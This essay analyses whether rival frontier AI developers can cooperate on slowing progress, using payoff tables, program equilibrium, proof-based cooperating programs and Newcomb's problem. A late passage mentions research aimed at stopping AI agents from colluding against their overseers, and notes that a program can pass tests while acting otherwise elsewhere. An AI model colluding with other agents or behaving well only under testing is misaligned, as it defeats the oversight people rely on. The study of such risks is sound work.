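# Cooperation among AI developers who can predict one another's decisions

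## Why restraint by one developer depends on the others

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They compete for customers, investors and researchers, and the heads of several have said that what they are building could end in catastrophe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, recounts that in September 2026 some of these rivals publicly backed "pacing", which means deliberately limiting the rate of frontier progress without stopping it.

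Any developer can slow down on its own, but how much it loses by doing so and how much safety improves depend on what the other developers do. Restraint here means delaying or limiting the training, internal use or release of a model for the sake of safety, despite losing some ground to competitors. Racing means training or releasing models as fast as possible.

### What a developer can hold back

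The earliest thing a developer can hold back is a training run, the long computation that produces a model. OpenAI paused its biggest run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 to tighten security and run more safety tests, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). A developer can also finish a model and limit its internal use. It gives up more by doing this now that developers use their models to do research. OpenAI says its AI agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. A developer can also keep the model from the public, as OpenAI was doing with its newest one in late September 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *AI developers face a classic prisoner's dilemma* (2026). A company that withholds a release but keeps using the model internally gives up revenue but retains most of its research speed, so a rival may not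 see this as much of a concession.

A developer that pauses for a month gives every competitor about a month to gain on it. 80,000 Hours expect the loss to grow as AI takes over more of the research, since rivals could then make several months of progress in that month. Companies already release models quickly. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in which ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026.

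Three researchers then at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, gave an earlier and more systematic account in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Careful development takes money for testing and rules out some lucrative products. It can also forfeit the advantages of coming first, such as customers who find switching tiresome and early access to scarce hardware, data and talent. People who repeat this argument often omit the paper's caution that companies entering a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that in many industries they do better than the pioneer.

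A careful developer does benefit by avoiding lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and buyers may pay more for a product they trust. These gains are weaker than in most industries, because buyers can't easily judge how safe an AI system is and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. The largest gain would be a lower chance of a disaster that harms everyone, including the careful developer, but a single company can't secure that gain if a rival builds the dangerous system anyway.

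### Two payoff tables

Suppose two developers, A and B, each either restrain or race. In game theory, a payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything the player cares about, including profit, survival, and reputation. A developer's payoff is T if it races alone, R if both restrain, P if both race, and S if it restrains alone. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

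Here is a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing gives A more in both cases, so it is A's dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had restrained. Mutual racing is also the only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

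In this game A gains nothing from a forecast of B's choice. Let p be the probability that A assigns to B's restraining. Restraint is then worth 3p to A and racing is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Racing comes out ahead by 1 + p, whatever p is. A developer certain of its rival's restraint has even more reason to race than one certain of the opposite. (All this takes B's choice as fixed while A deliberates. If B's choice depends on what B expects of A, the sum changes.)

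Now change two of the numbers. Let joint restraint be worth 4 and racing alone only 3, perhaps because the lone racer also has to live with the danger it creates. The result is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a rabbit alone:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither strategy dominates. Restraint is the best reply to restraint (4 against 3) and racing is the best reply to racing (1 against 0), so there are two Nash equilibria. Which one the developers reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A's expected payoff is 4p from restraint and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from racing. Restraint is better when p exceeds one half. A developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back should therefore hold back too, and if it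 thinks the chance is 40% it should race, even though its payoffs and its opinion of the dangers are the same in both cases.

### Which game describes AI development

In the models that researchers have worked out, developers' belief in the risks determines whether racing is the dominant strategy. Most commentary instead assumes a prisoner's dilemma. For instance, *Ninguém freia sozinho* (2026), a column in Exame, says that accelerating is the dominant strategy for AI companies no matter how strongly their executives believe in the risks, though the models make that last part doubtful.

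The clearest of these models is in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation. Its players are two countries, but the arithmetic would be the same for two companies. The model assumes that exactly one player will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Whoever builds it gets a first prize and the other gets a second prize. Each player chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower player's chance drops to some x below one half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control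 over the system, or conflict between great powers.

If the rival keeps to the baseline, a player who accelerates gains (0.5 − x) × (first prize − second prize) but loses c. If the rival accelerates, the player loses c either way, so accelerating brings the same gain with no further loss. Accelerating is therefore always the best reply to a rival who accelerates. It is also the best reply to a rival who keeps to the baseline if the gain exceeds c, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If c exceeds the gain, the game is a stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which both players accelerate and another in which both keep to the baseline.

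If the first prize is 10, the second is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain from accelerating is 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2. With a shared cost of 1, the payoffs are T = 7, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 3, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With a shared cost of 4, they are T = 4, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0. This is a stag hunt, in which restraint has the higher expected payoff once the rival is more than 50% likely to restrain.

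With the same payoffs, the confidence a player needs that its rival will also hold back equals the gain divided by c. If c is 2.1, just high enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, the player must be about 95% sure. Restraint can therefore be nearly as hard to achieve in a stag hunt as in a prisoner's dilemma with similar payoffs.

Abraham and colleagues also model a version in which the choice repeats until AGI arrives and ordinary commercial returns from each round also count. If careful development by both earns more per round than accelerating alone does, and AGI probably won't arrive in the current round, restraint can hold even where the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. Developers can also threaten to accelerate permanently after one breach, which supports restraint when the returns to mutual care are high enough, but only deters breaches that the other side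 can detect.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, reaches the same two cases by a different argument and applies it to Anthropic and OpenAI as well as to the United States and China. The essay sets the payoff at zero if nobody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A side that builds it first and keeps control gains W, and the other side loses W. The first builder loses control with probability q, in which case both sides lose D. A lone builder's expected payoff is therefore (1 − q)W − qD. Racing against a restrained rival is better than restraint only if this payoff is positive, which requires q to be below W/(W + D).

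So if doom is bad enough, even a small chance of it means the developers are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold is a 10% chance if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who holds that mutual deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. With these payoffs, the threshold would be 50% only for someone who thinks doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more, and the author concludes that an agreement is feasible by the developers' own estimates.

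Whether cooperation is feasible depends on how confident a developer can be that its rival will hold back. At the crossover, it would have to be certain. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, a developer needs about 90% confidence when the chance of doom is 11%, and about 44% when it is 20%. The author says the hard part is verification and assurance, and the arithmetic supports this.

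The ratio of D to W is also disputed. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that for an individual who expects superintelligence to cure ageing, winning might be as good as doom is bad. The author granted that heads of AI companies may well reason this way. If they do, the prisoner's dilemma applies to companies across a far wider range of risk estimates than the essay's headline figures suggest.

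In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the stronger claim that racing is self-defeating. Their argument is about states, not companies. Advocates of an American race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on these assumptions, a rival state would have reason to attack the project before it finished. A system able to overpower the armies of great powers would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and whoever controlled it could overpower democratic institutions at home. They conclude that each state should prefer that nobody race, and would race only if it expected the other to.

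They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, and illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each if both developers cooperate and 1 each if both race. If only one cooperates, one developer gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their argument works only if the lone racer gets the 2. (Read in the usual order, their printed table gives the 2 to the lone cooperator, which would make cooperation the better choice whatever the rival did.) With 2 going to the lone racer, cooperating has the higher expected payoff once the rival is more than about 11% likely to cooperate, which is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still suffice.

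Little of this applies directly to companies. Anthropic, for example, doesn't expect Google to bomb its data centres. The danger of losing control does apply, because it would affect a company as well as its rivals, so the size of c in the RAND model matters here too. Analysts also disagree about states. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that they end up sabotaging each other.

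The developers may be in neither game. If they see little risk, they may prefer racing by both to restraint by both, which leaves them nothing to cooperate about. Game theorists call this case Deadlock. Each round of a laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this form, with T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Over the whole race, however, two players who always choose the safe option expect 59 each, while two who always choose the unsafe one expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better for both once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%.

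Fudenberg and Koh built the newest model with firms as the players. Two profit-maximising companies choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint, or pacing, is not. When the risk is intermediate, both are equilibria, as in the stag hunt. When it is high, only pacing is an equilibrium, a result that neither of the two tables allows. In this model the danger depends only on the leader, so a company that is ahead can reduce it by stopping, even while its rival is still catching up. Faster safety research and more patient companies also favour pacing. The companies in the model care only about profit, and pacing would be easier still if they gave weight to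 the harm to everyone else.

A developer's situation becomes less like a prisoner's dilemma and more like a stag hunt as the developer comes to believe that racing endangers the racer too, that coming second is tolerable, or that extra speed adds little to its chance of coming first. The situation becomes more like a prisoner's dilemma again if the developer thinks the winner takes everything. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, warns against inferring these beliefs from behaviour, and adds that people who are visibly going fast may still be wrong that going fast is good for them, even from a selfish point of view.

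Two developers may also disagree about the risk. Suppose A fears a catastrophe and has the payoffs of the stag hunt, while B thinks the danger is remote and has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. B races, because racing is better for B whatever A does. A would have held back if B had, but it predicts that B will race, so it races too. A therefore has to consider B's view of the risk as well as its own.

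### Five factors, and two kinds of knowledge about a rival

Askell and colleagues had set out the general condition in 2019. In the letters used here, a developer should restrain if pR + (1 − p)S is greater than pT + (1 − p)P. They drew five factors that favour cooperation from this condition: high trust (a higher p), shared upside (a higher R), low exposure (a smaller loss from restraining alone, which raises S), low advantage (a lower T) and shared downside (a lower P). Two of these change between the prisoner's dilemma above and the stag hunt, as shared upside (R) rises from 3 to 4 and the payoff for racing alone (T) falls from 5 to 3.

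They thought that trust and incentives reinforce each other. When a company visibly trusts its rival more, the rival has more reason to trust it in return, and distrust builds in the same way. But in the prisoner's dilemma above, trust doesn't help until the payoffs change. The advantage of racing grows from 1 to 2 as p goes from zero to one, so greater trust makes racing more tempting.

In the stag hunt, a developer's best choice depends on p, its forecast of what its rival will decide. Such a forecast is a choice prediction. Capability information is knowledge of how far along the rival is, such as how large its current training run is or what its unreleased model can do. The two are easy to confuse because the same sources often supply both. Suppose A learns that B has finished a model as good as A's own. A now knows what B could release next week, but not whether B will release it, which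 depends on whether B fears the model.

Information about rivals' capabilities mostly affects the payoffs. Askell and colleagues expect close competition to make cooperation harder, because a small burst of speed is worth more when the front-runners are level. News that a rival has drawn level can therefore raise T and make racing more attractive. But secrecy can also make cooperation harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress until they deploy it, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

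## Restraint between developers who can read each other's decision rules

In the prisoner's dilemma above, forecasting B's choice didn't help A, because B's choice stayed the same whatever A did. Suppose instead that each developer writes a rule for choosing between restraint and racing, and that each rule can take the other as input before either developer acts. The payoffs stay the same (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0). But submitting a rule that races may now change what B's rule does, which is enough to make joint restraint an equilibrium in a game played only once.

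The single round matters because a developer deciding whether to train a system that might cause a catastrophe can't count on further rounds. Repetition can also support restraint, as in the RAND model. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) gives the standard result that patient players who keep meeting can sustain any outcome that leaves each of them at least as well off as it could guarantee on its own.

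### From conditional choices to readable programs

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain by committing to a choice that depends on what the other side does. In a 1971 book, Nigel Howard studied such conditional choices in the prisoner's dilemma. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) says that in his "metagames", only one player at a time can condition their choice on the other's action, while the other picks a fixed action.

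Mutual restraint won't last here if only one developer conditions its choice on the other's. Suppose A adopts the rule "restrain if B restrains, race if B races". B gets 3 by restraining and 1 by racing, so B restrains. But A would then do better to drop the rule and race, because racing gets it 5 instead of 3.

If each developer's action depends on the other's, their rules may not determine a single outcome. When A matches B's action and B does the opposite of A's, no pair of actions fits both rules. When each matches the other, joint restraint and joint racing both fit. Bastianello and Ismail resolve this with a convention. If one of the outcomes that fit is at least as good for everyone as all the others, it happens. Otherwise, everyone receives the worst payoff in the game. Under that convention, two matching rules produce joint restraint, and neither developer gains by switching to another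 rule. This result depends largely on the convention, though, and nobody imposes it on AI companies.

The problem goes away if each rule responds to the other side's rule instead of its action. Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet took this route in 2010 with what they called commitment devices, which they meant mainly as a model of promises between human institutions, such as legal contracts and price competition between firms. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, had already done it with computer programs. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a text that another program can read. So each player can submit this one:

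*If the other program is identical to this one, restrain. Otherwise, race.*

If both developers submit this program, the texts match and each gets 3. If A submits anything else, the texts differ and B's program races, so A gets 1 at best. The same holds for B, so neither developer can gain by changing only its own program. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

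*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the same rule to two 1980s papers, one by R. Preston McAfee and one by J. V. Howard (not the Howard who developed metagame theory). J. V. Howard also described an older argument for cooperating, that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same answer, just as two good students do when given the same sum. The matching program doesn't need to assume that its rival is fully rational, because it checks the rival's decision rule directly.

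A rule that cooperates only when the other side's text matches its own will reject rules that mean the same thing. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two such programs will race against each other if one side adds even a comment to its code, or if they are faithful versions in different programming languages. The same would happen to two AI companies whose lawyers had separately drafted policies with the same meaning. A rule could include a list of acceptable texts, but somebody would have to work out beforehand which texts belong on it. Barasz and colleagues expected a population of such rules to split into cliques that refuse to cooperate with one another.

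### Rules that look for a proof

A cares about how B's rule will behave, whatever its wording. A's rule could predict this most directly by running B's rule, but if B's rule also begins by running A's, each run starts another and neither rule ever finishes.

Barasz and colleagues designed a program called FairBot that tries to prove what the other program will do instead of running it. FairBot restrains if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will restrain against it. Otherwise it races. Arithmetic is enough for these proofs because logicians can encode programs as numbers. As long as the axioms don't prove anything false, FairBot never restrains while the other program races.

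When two FairBots meet, both restrain, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It is natural to expect both to give up and race, since each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Critch reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists asked about this, and all of them got it wrong at first.

By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove "if X has a proof in this system, then X is true" for some X, then it can prove X itself. This is surprising because we would like to believe the conditional for every X. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. Most people would agree that if the hypothesis has a proof, it is true. But a system that could prove this about its own proofs could also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. A sound system can therefore prove the conditional only when X is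 provable.

Two FairBots are such a case. Let J be the statement "A and B both restrain".

1. Suppose J has a proof. Then there is a proof that B restrains, so A's program finds it and restrains. B's program does the same.
2. So if J has a proof, J is true. This follows from the text of the two programs, and the formal system can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove J.
4. Both programs find a proof and restrain.

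A sentence that refers to itself resolves the circularity. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) explains roughly how. Take the sentence "if this sentence has a proof, both will restrain", and suppose it has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that the proof exists, and combining the two gives a proof that both will restrain. Both programs then find that proof and restrain. So if the sentence has a proof, both restrain, which is what the sentence asserts. That argument is itself a proof of the sentence, so both restrain.

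FairBots don't need identical code to restrain together. They can be written in different languages, and some can reason from different axioms. The pair is also a program equilibrium. The appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that showing this requires checking that the programs cooperate and that neither developer can gain by switching programs. The second condition is easy to check, because FairBot never restrains against a program that races, so a rival that switches to one gets 1 instead of 3.

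Barasz and colleagues still thought FairBot too generous, since it restrains even against a program that restrains unconditionally, and so gets 3 when it could have had 5 by racing. Their next version, PrudentBot, requires a second proof, that the other program would race against one that always races. PrudentBot restrains with itself and with FairBot but races against the unconditional restrainer, which is an improvement by the payoffs in the table. If AI companies followed the same rule, they would race against a developer that restrained on principle, whatever its rivals did.

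Barasz and colleagues mostly worked with programs that can search forever for a proof. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches that stop after proofs of k characters, which is the version any real system would need. If k is too small, both programs race. Above some threshold, both hold back, even if different people wrote them, as long as each holds back when it finds a short enough proof that the other will. Critch, Dennis and Russell show that this can also work without certainty. If each program holds back with 95% probability once it has proved that the other will do so with at least 95% probability, both hold back at least 90% of the time.

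Blind search is impractically slow because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. But designers can choose the search order, and if both programs try the known proof of joint restraint first, they finish in a fraction of a second.

### Rules that copy a simulated rival

Running the rival's program can also work, provided the chain of simulations can stop. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that chooses restraint with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates how the rival's program would play against it and copies that move. He compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

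When two of these programs meet with ε = 0.05, each simulation has a 5% chance of restraining outright and a 95% chance of starting another simulation. The chain averages 20 levels. It always ends with a program that restrains outright, and every level above copies that choice, so both developers restrain and each gets 3.

If the rival submits a program that always races, Oesterheld's program restrains 5% of the time and races otherwise, so the rival earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, compared with the 3 it would get by restraining. A rival that tosses a fair coin every time, in the simulations as well as in the real game, gets about 2.34. The developer using Oesterheld's program loses little against a constant racer, getting 0.95 instead of the 1 it would get by racing. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the program take longer to run, with the chain of simulations averaging 100 levels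 at ε = 0.01.

Researchers disagree about which repair is more practical. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, favour simulation and note that it treats programs that behave identically in the same way. Critch, Dennis and Russell argue that a well-ordered search for proofs can be faster. Oesterheld's program has trouble with more than two players, which matters here because there are more than two frontier developers. With three players, a straightforward extension would start two new simulations 95% of the time, so the number running would nearly double at each level and the program might never finish. Cooper and colleagues have a more general version meant to deal with this.

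### Small changes that destroy cooperation

Critch, Dennis and Russell model institutions as programs that other institutions can read, and they mainly compare two rules. An institution following the cautious rule races unless it finds a proof that its rival will restrain, which makes it a FairBot with a limited search. An institution following the trusting rule restrains unless it finds a proof that its rival will race. The trusting rule seems like the better basis for cooperation, because an institution following it restrains by default and never takes advantage of a rival that restrains.

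If they can search long enough proofs, two cautious rules both restrain and two trusting rules both race. The argument for the trusting pair is the one above with "restrain" and "race" swapped. If there is a proof that both will race, each rule finds it and races, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. But a trusting rule restrains if it can search only very short proofs. With a limit of ten characters, it restrains even against a program that always races, because ten characters are too few to prove that the program races.

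Critch and colleagues warn that two institutions may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict that it will defect. If they then reveal their inner workings to each other, each may become able to predict the other's defection, and that prediction may cause the defection. They advise institutions to switch from trusting policies to cautious ones before revealing their inner workings.

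*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a specific proof system, an earlier conjecture that when a cautious rule meets a trusting one, the cautious rule races and the trusting one restrains. Swapping the words "restrain" and "race" throughout turns each rule into the other and every proof into an equally long one, so the two rules must take opposite actions. The cautious rule never restrains while the other races, so it must be the one that races, and it gets 5 while the trusting rule gets 0.

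The rule "race if you can prove that, if you restrain, the rival will race; otherwise restrain" looks like self-defence, and Critch and colleagues had stated that it restrains against a rival that always restrains. Duclaux and colleagues correct this, proving that the rule races against every rival if it has enough room to search for proofs. In formal logic, "if I restrain, the rival races" counts as true whenever I don't restrain, so a proof that the rule will race also proves the condition for racing. Löb's theorem then implies that the rule races. Since three specialists misjudged a one-sentence rule, a company's lawyers could also misjudge a fifty-page policy.

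It is doubtful how much of this applies to people. Critch and colleagues say that their theorems require reasoners who can represent their own chains of inference and the effort these take, and company boards do not make decisions by searching for proofs. Self-fulfilling expectations do occur in economics, and several economists have used them to explain currency crises. But Critch and colleagues also quote Paul Krugman's view that the crises of the 1990s support this explanation less well than some researchers claimed, because it is hard to tell a panic that need not have happened from a justified one.

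### Many equilibria, some of them bad

Readable decision rules make joint restraint possible but do not guarantee it. If B submits a program that always races, A can do no better than to race too, so it is still an equilibrium for both to race.

There are also many equilibria in between. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure against a rival determined to hurt it, which is 1 in the table used here. For example, both developers might submit the same program, under which A always restrains, B tosses a coin to decide whether to restrain, and either of them races if the other submits anything different. A then expects 1.5 and B expects 4. The arrangement is unfair to A, but A would get at most 1 by changing its program.

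Each developer would prefer B's role. If each submits the version that favours itself, the texts don't match, so both race. Proof-based rules have the same problem. Barasz and colleagues concede that in games with more than one reasonable bargain, programs like theirs turn the problem into one of bargaining but don't help solve it.

The range of equilibria can be even wider with more players. Bastianello and Ismail show that with four or more players, if disagreement gives everyone the worst payoff, conditional strategies can support any combination of actions. One developer could restrain itself while all the others race, for example. The players can choose their strategies so that if any one of them deviates, no outcome is consistent with all the strategies and everyone gets the worst payoff.

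Duclaux and colleagues found three groups of equilibria among eight particular programs that could read one another fully. In one group both players always cooperate, in another both always defect, and in the third they cooperate together 11 times in 18. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common, and every population ended up fully cooperative. This is encouraging, but a few companies making one large decision each can't rely on that kind of adjustment over time.

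### When each side sees only part of the other's rule

Duclaux and colleagues then studied the case where a program can't read its rival's text and receives only a set of probabilities about which program the rival has submitted. They treat cooperation as the bad outcome because they want to stop AI agents from colluding against the people who oversee them, but the mathematics is the same when cooperation is the goal, as it is here.

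It is provably an equilibrium for both developers to race, however much or little each can see, and joint restraint can provably fail completely. A developer has undetectable deviations if, whatever rule it has submitted and whatever it learns about its rival, it could have submitted another rule that looks the same to the rival but takes whichever action the developer likes. If both developers have undetectable deviations and neither randomises its choice of rule, the equilibrium outcomes with readable rules are the same as those of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, this means that both race.

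The reason is that if both were restraining, A could replace its rule with a lookalike that races. B would see no difference and would go on restraining, so A would get 5 instead of 3. Even knowing a great deal about A's rule won't help B unless what B sees has some connection with what A will do. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of testing. If B knows only how A's program behaved in a set of tests, A can submit one that behaves well in those tests and does whatever A wants elsewhere.

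The results between full visibility and this extreme come from simulations rather than a theorem. The simulations used the same eight programs, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They varied how much of the uncertainty about the rival's program each side could remove, and how much confidence a program required before it cooperated. When programs required 80% confidence and 47% of the uncertainty was removed, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50% confidence needed 14% of the uncertainty removed if the signal was about the rival's behaviour, or 7% if it was about the rival's text. Programs that required certainty needed full visibility.

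The direction of these results is more believable than the numbers. The results come from eight programs, and the outcomes of some pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Under the other answer to that problem, high visibility still produced full cooperation, but the single sharp threshold disappeared. The results also don't settle whether more visibility always helps.

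### How much of a company is readable

Critch, Dennis and Russell start from the observation that one company can read another's bylaws. Barasz and colleagues were more cautious. They thought governments and corporations resemble the programs they studied more than individual people do, but did not consider it straightforward to apply their results to these organizations.

A program's text determines what it does, the rival reads the same text that runs, and nobody changes it after the rival reads it and before the program acts. Company documents vary widely in how far they have these properties.

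Bylaws bind the company, and changing them usually takes a formal vote. But they mostly settle who decides, and seldom what the decision will be. If developer A's bylaws let a majority of directors block a release, developer B learns who can block it but very little about how they will vote. B learns much about the result only if the bylaws tie an action to a specific trigger, such as by requiring A to halt training when a named test fails.

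Safety policies look most like code, because companies often write them as conditions and responses and could easily make the responses depend on what rivals do. But someone inside the company has to decide what counts as an adequate safeguard, and the company can usually rewrite its own policy. The rest of its decision rule is hardly readable, since it includes the chief executive's judgement, pressure from investors, unwritten exceptions, and whether staff would go along with a decision to race. B would most need to simulate these factors to use Oesterheld's rule, but it has no copy of A's board to run.

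Critch and colleagues sketch what a human version would require. Representatives of each institution would inspect the other's policies, culture and personnel, and attach their records to a signed statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement would contain no penalties and wouldn't be a contract. Members of both institutions would read it, and if each institution has a settled policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will, the prediction comes true. This argument is circular in the same way as the FairBots' argument, and Critch and colleagues suggest that it could be just as valid.

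The weak point is the assumption that A's policy is settled. In a prisoner's dilemma, once A is sure of B's restraint, A can race and raise its payoff by 2. Unlike a program, A's board can reconsider at that point. For the statement to hold, A's policy has to be harder to change than B's restraint is to reverse, so that B can see an amendment coming and respond before A profits.

A stag hunt requires much less of the developers, because A has no reason to abandon its policy once B is committed. Each developer would only need to read the other well enough to be confident of what the other already prefers to do, and a policy that either could revoke at any time might be enough.

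## How accurate a prediction must be

AI companies can't read each other's decision rules in full, but they can guess at each other's decisions. A company may expect a rival with similar staff and information to make the same decision it does. The earlier calculation for the prisoner's dilemma, in which racing always came out ahead, treated B's choice as fixed while A deliberated. If B tends to choose as A does, A may need a different calculation. Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether it does, mostly in discussing a puzzle about two boxes.

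### Two boxes and two prisoners

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A woman sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that contains either $1 million or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before she chooses, a predictor who is almost always right about such choices puts the $1 million in the opaque box only if he expects her to leave the $1,000.

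A person facing Newcomb's problem could reason that she should take one box, because almost everyone who does gets $1 million and almost everyone who takes both gets $1,000. She could also reason that she should take both, because the million is either in the box already or not, and taking both gets her an extra $1,000 either way. Nozick reported that people divided almost evenly, and that many on each side thought the other side was just being silly.

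In 1975 the political scientist Steven Brams connected Newcomb's problem with the prisoner's dilemma. He treated one prisoner as a leader and the other as a follower, who predicts the leader's choice and responds in kind, and he thought the idea was relevant to arms races. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, went further and argued that the two problems are the same. In his version, prisoners A and B can each take $1,000, and each gets a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. B's choice therefore serves as the prediction of A's. It needn't come before A's choice, and nobody needs to think of it as a prediction. It only has to be some guide to what A will do, and A must not be able to influence it.

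Lewis says the best way to predict a person is to put a replica of him in a replica of his situation and watch. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same position. A rival AI company is a rough replica in this sense, and it may be too rough. Sobel (1991) argues in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* that only some prisoner's dilemmas are two Newcomb problems side by side. If company A thinks company B's choice is unrelated to its own, both causal and evidential reasoning lead A to race.

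### The threshold

Let m be the probability that B's choice matches A's, whichever choice A makes. If A restrains, B restrains with probability m, so A can expect mR + (1 − m)S. If A races, B races with probability m, so A can expect mP + (1 − m)T. Restraint gives the higher figure when m(R − P) is greater than (1 − m)(T − S), which is the same as

m > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, T − S is 5 and R − P is 2, so restraint has the higher expected payoff only if the match probability exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. At 90%, the expected payoff is 2.7 for restraint and 1.4 for racing, while at 60% it is 1.8 for restraint and 2.6 for racing.

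The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. In Lewis's game, a prisoner gives up only a thousand to give the other a million, so the threshold is 50.05%, and a replica barely more accurate than a coin toss would be enough. In the RAND model's prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 7, 6, 5 and 3, the threshold is 80%. In the stag hunt it is 50%, as before.

Using a single number for m hides a difficulty, because B may be better at matching one of A's choices than the other. Let u be the probability that B restrains if A restrains, and v the probability that B races if A races. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is then worth 3u and racing is worth 5(1 − v) + v, or 5 − 4v. Restraint comes out ahead when

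3u + 4v > 5.

If u and v are equal, this gives 5/7 again. But a high rate of agreement isn't enough, because B's choice has to vary with A's. Suppose B restrains nine times in ten whatever A does. If A restrains, their choices match 90% of the time, far above 5/7. Yet u is 0.9 and v is only 0.1, so the left side comes to 3.1 and A does better by racing.

### Whether a match is a reason to restrain

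These sums weight each of A's possible results by its probability, given A's action. Evidential decision theory is the view that a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected payoff calculated this way. Causal decision theory is the view that an agent should count only what its action would cause, and not what the action merely indicates.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis says that people who take one box see a choice between a million and a thousand. He takes both boxes himself because, he argues, the chooser has no control over whether the million is there. He argues that each prisoner should likewise betray the other, however alike they are and even if both are certain that they will decide alike, because neither's choice affects whether the other betrays him.

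In the notation above, Lewis would have A assign the same probability to B's restraint whether A restrains or races. Then v equals 1 − u, and the left side of the inequality becomes 4 − u, which can never exceed 5. A more accurate forecast does not change this argument. A causal decision theorist can accept that when the match probability is 90%, developers who restrain will average 2.7 and developers who race will average 1.4. On this view, the restrainers do better because most of them face restrained rivals, and any restrainer with a restrained rival would have got 5 instead of 3 by racing.

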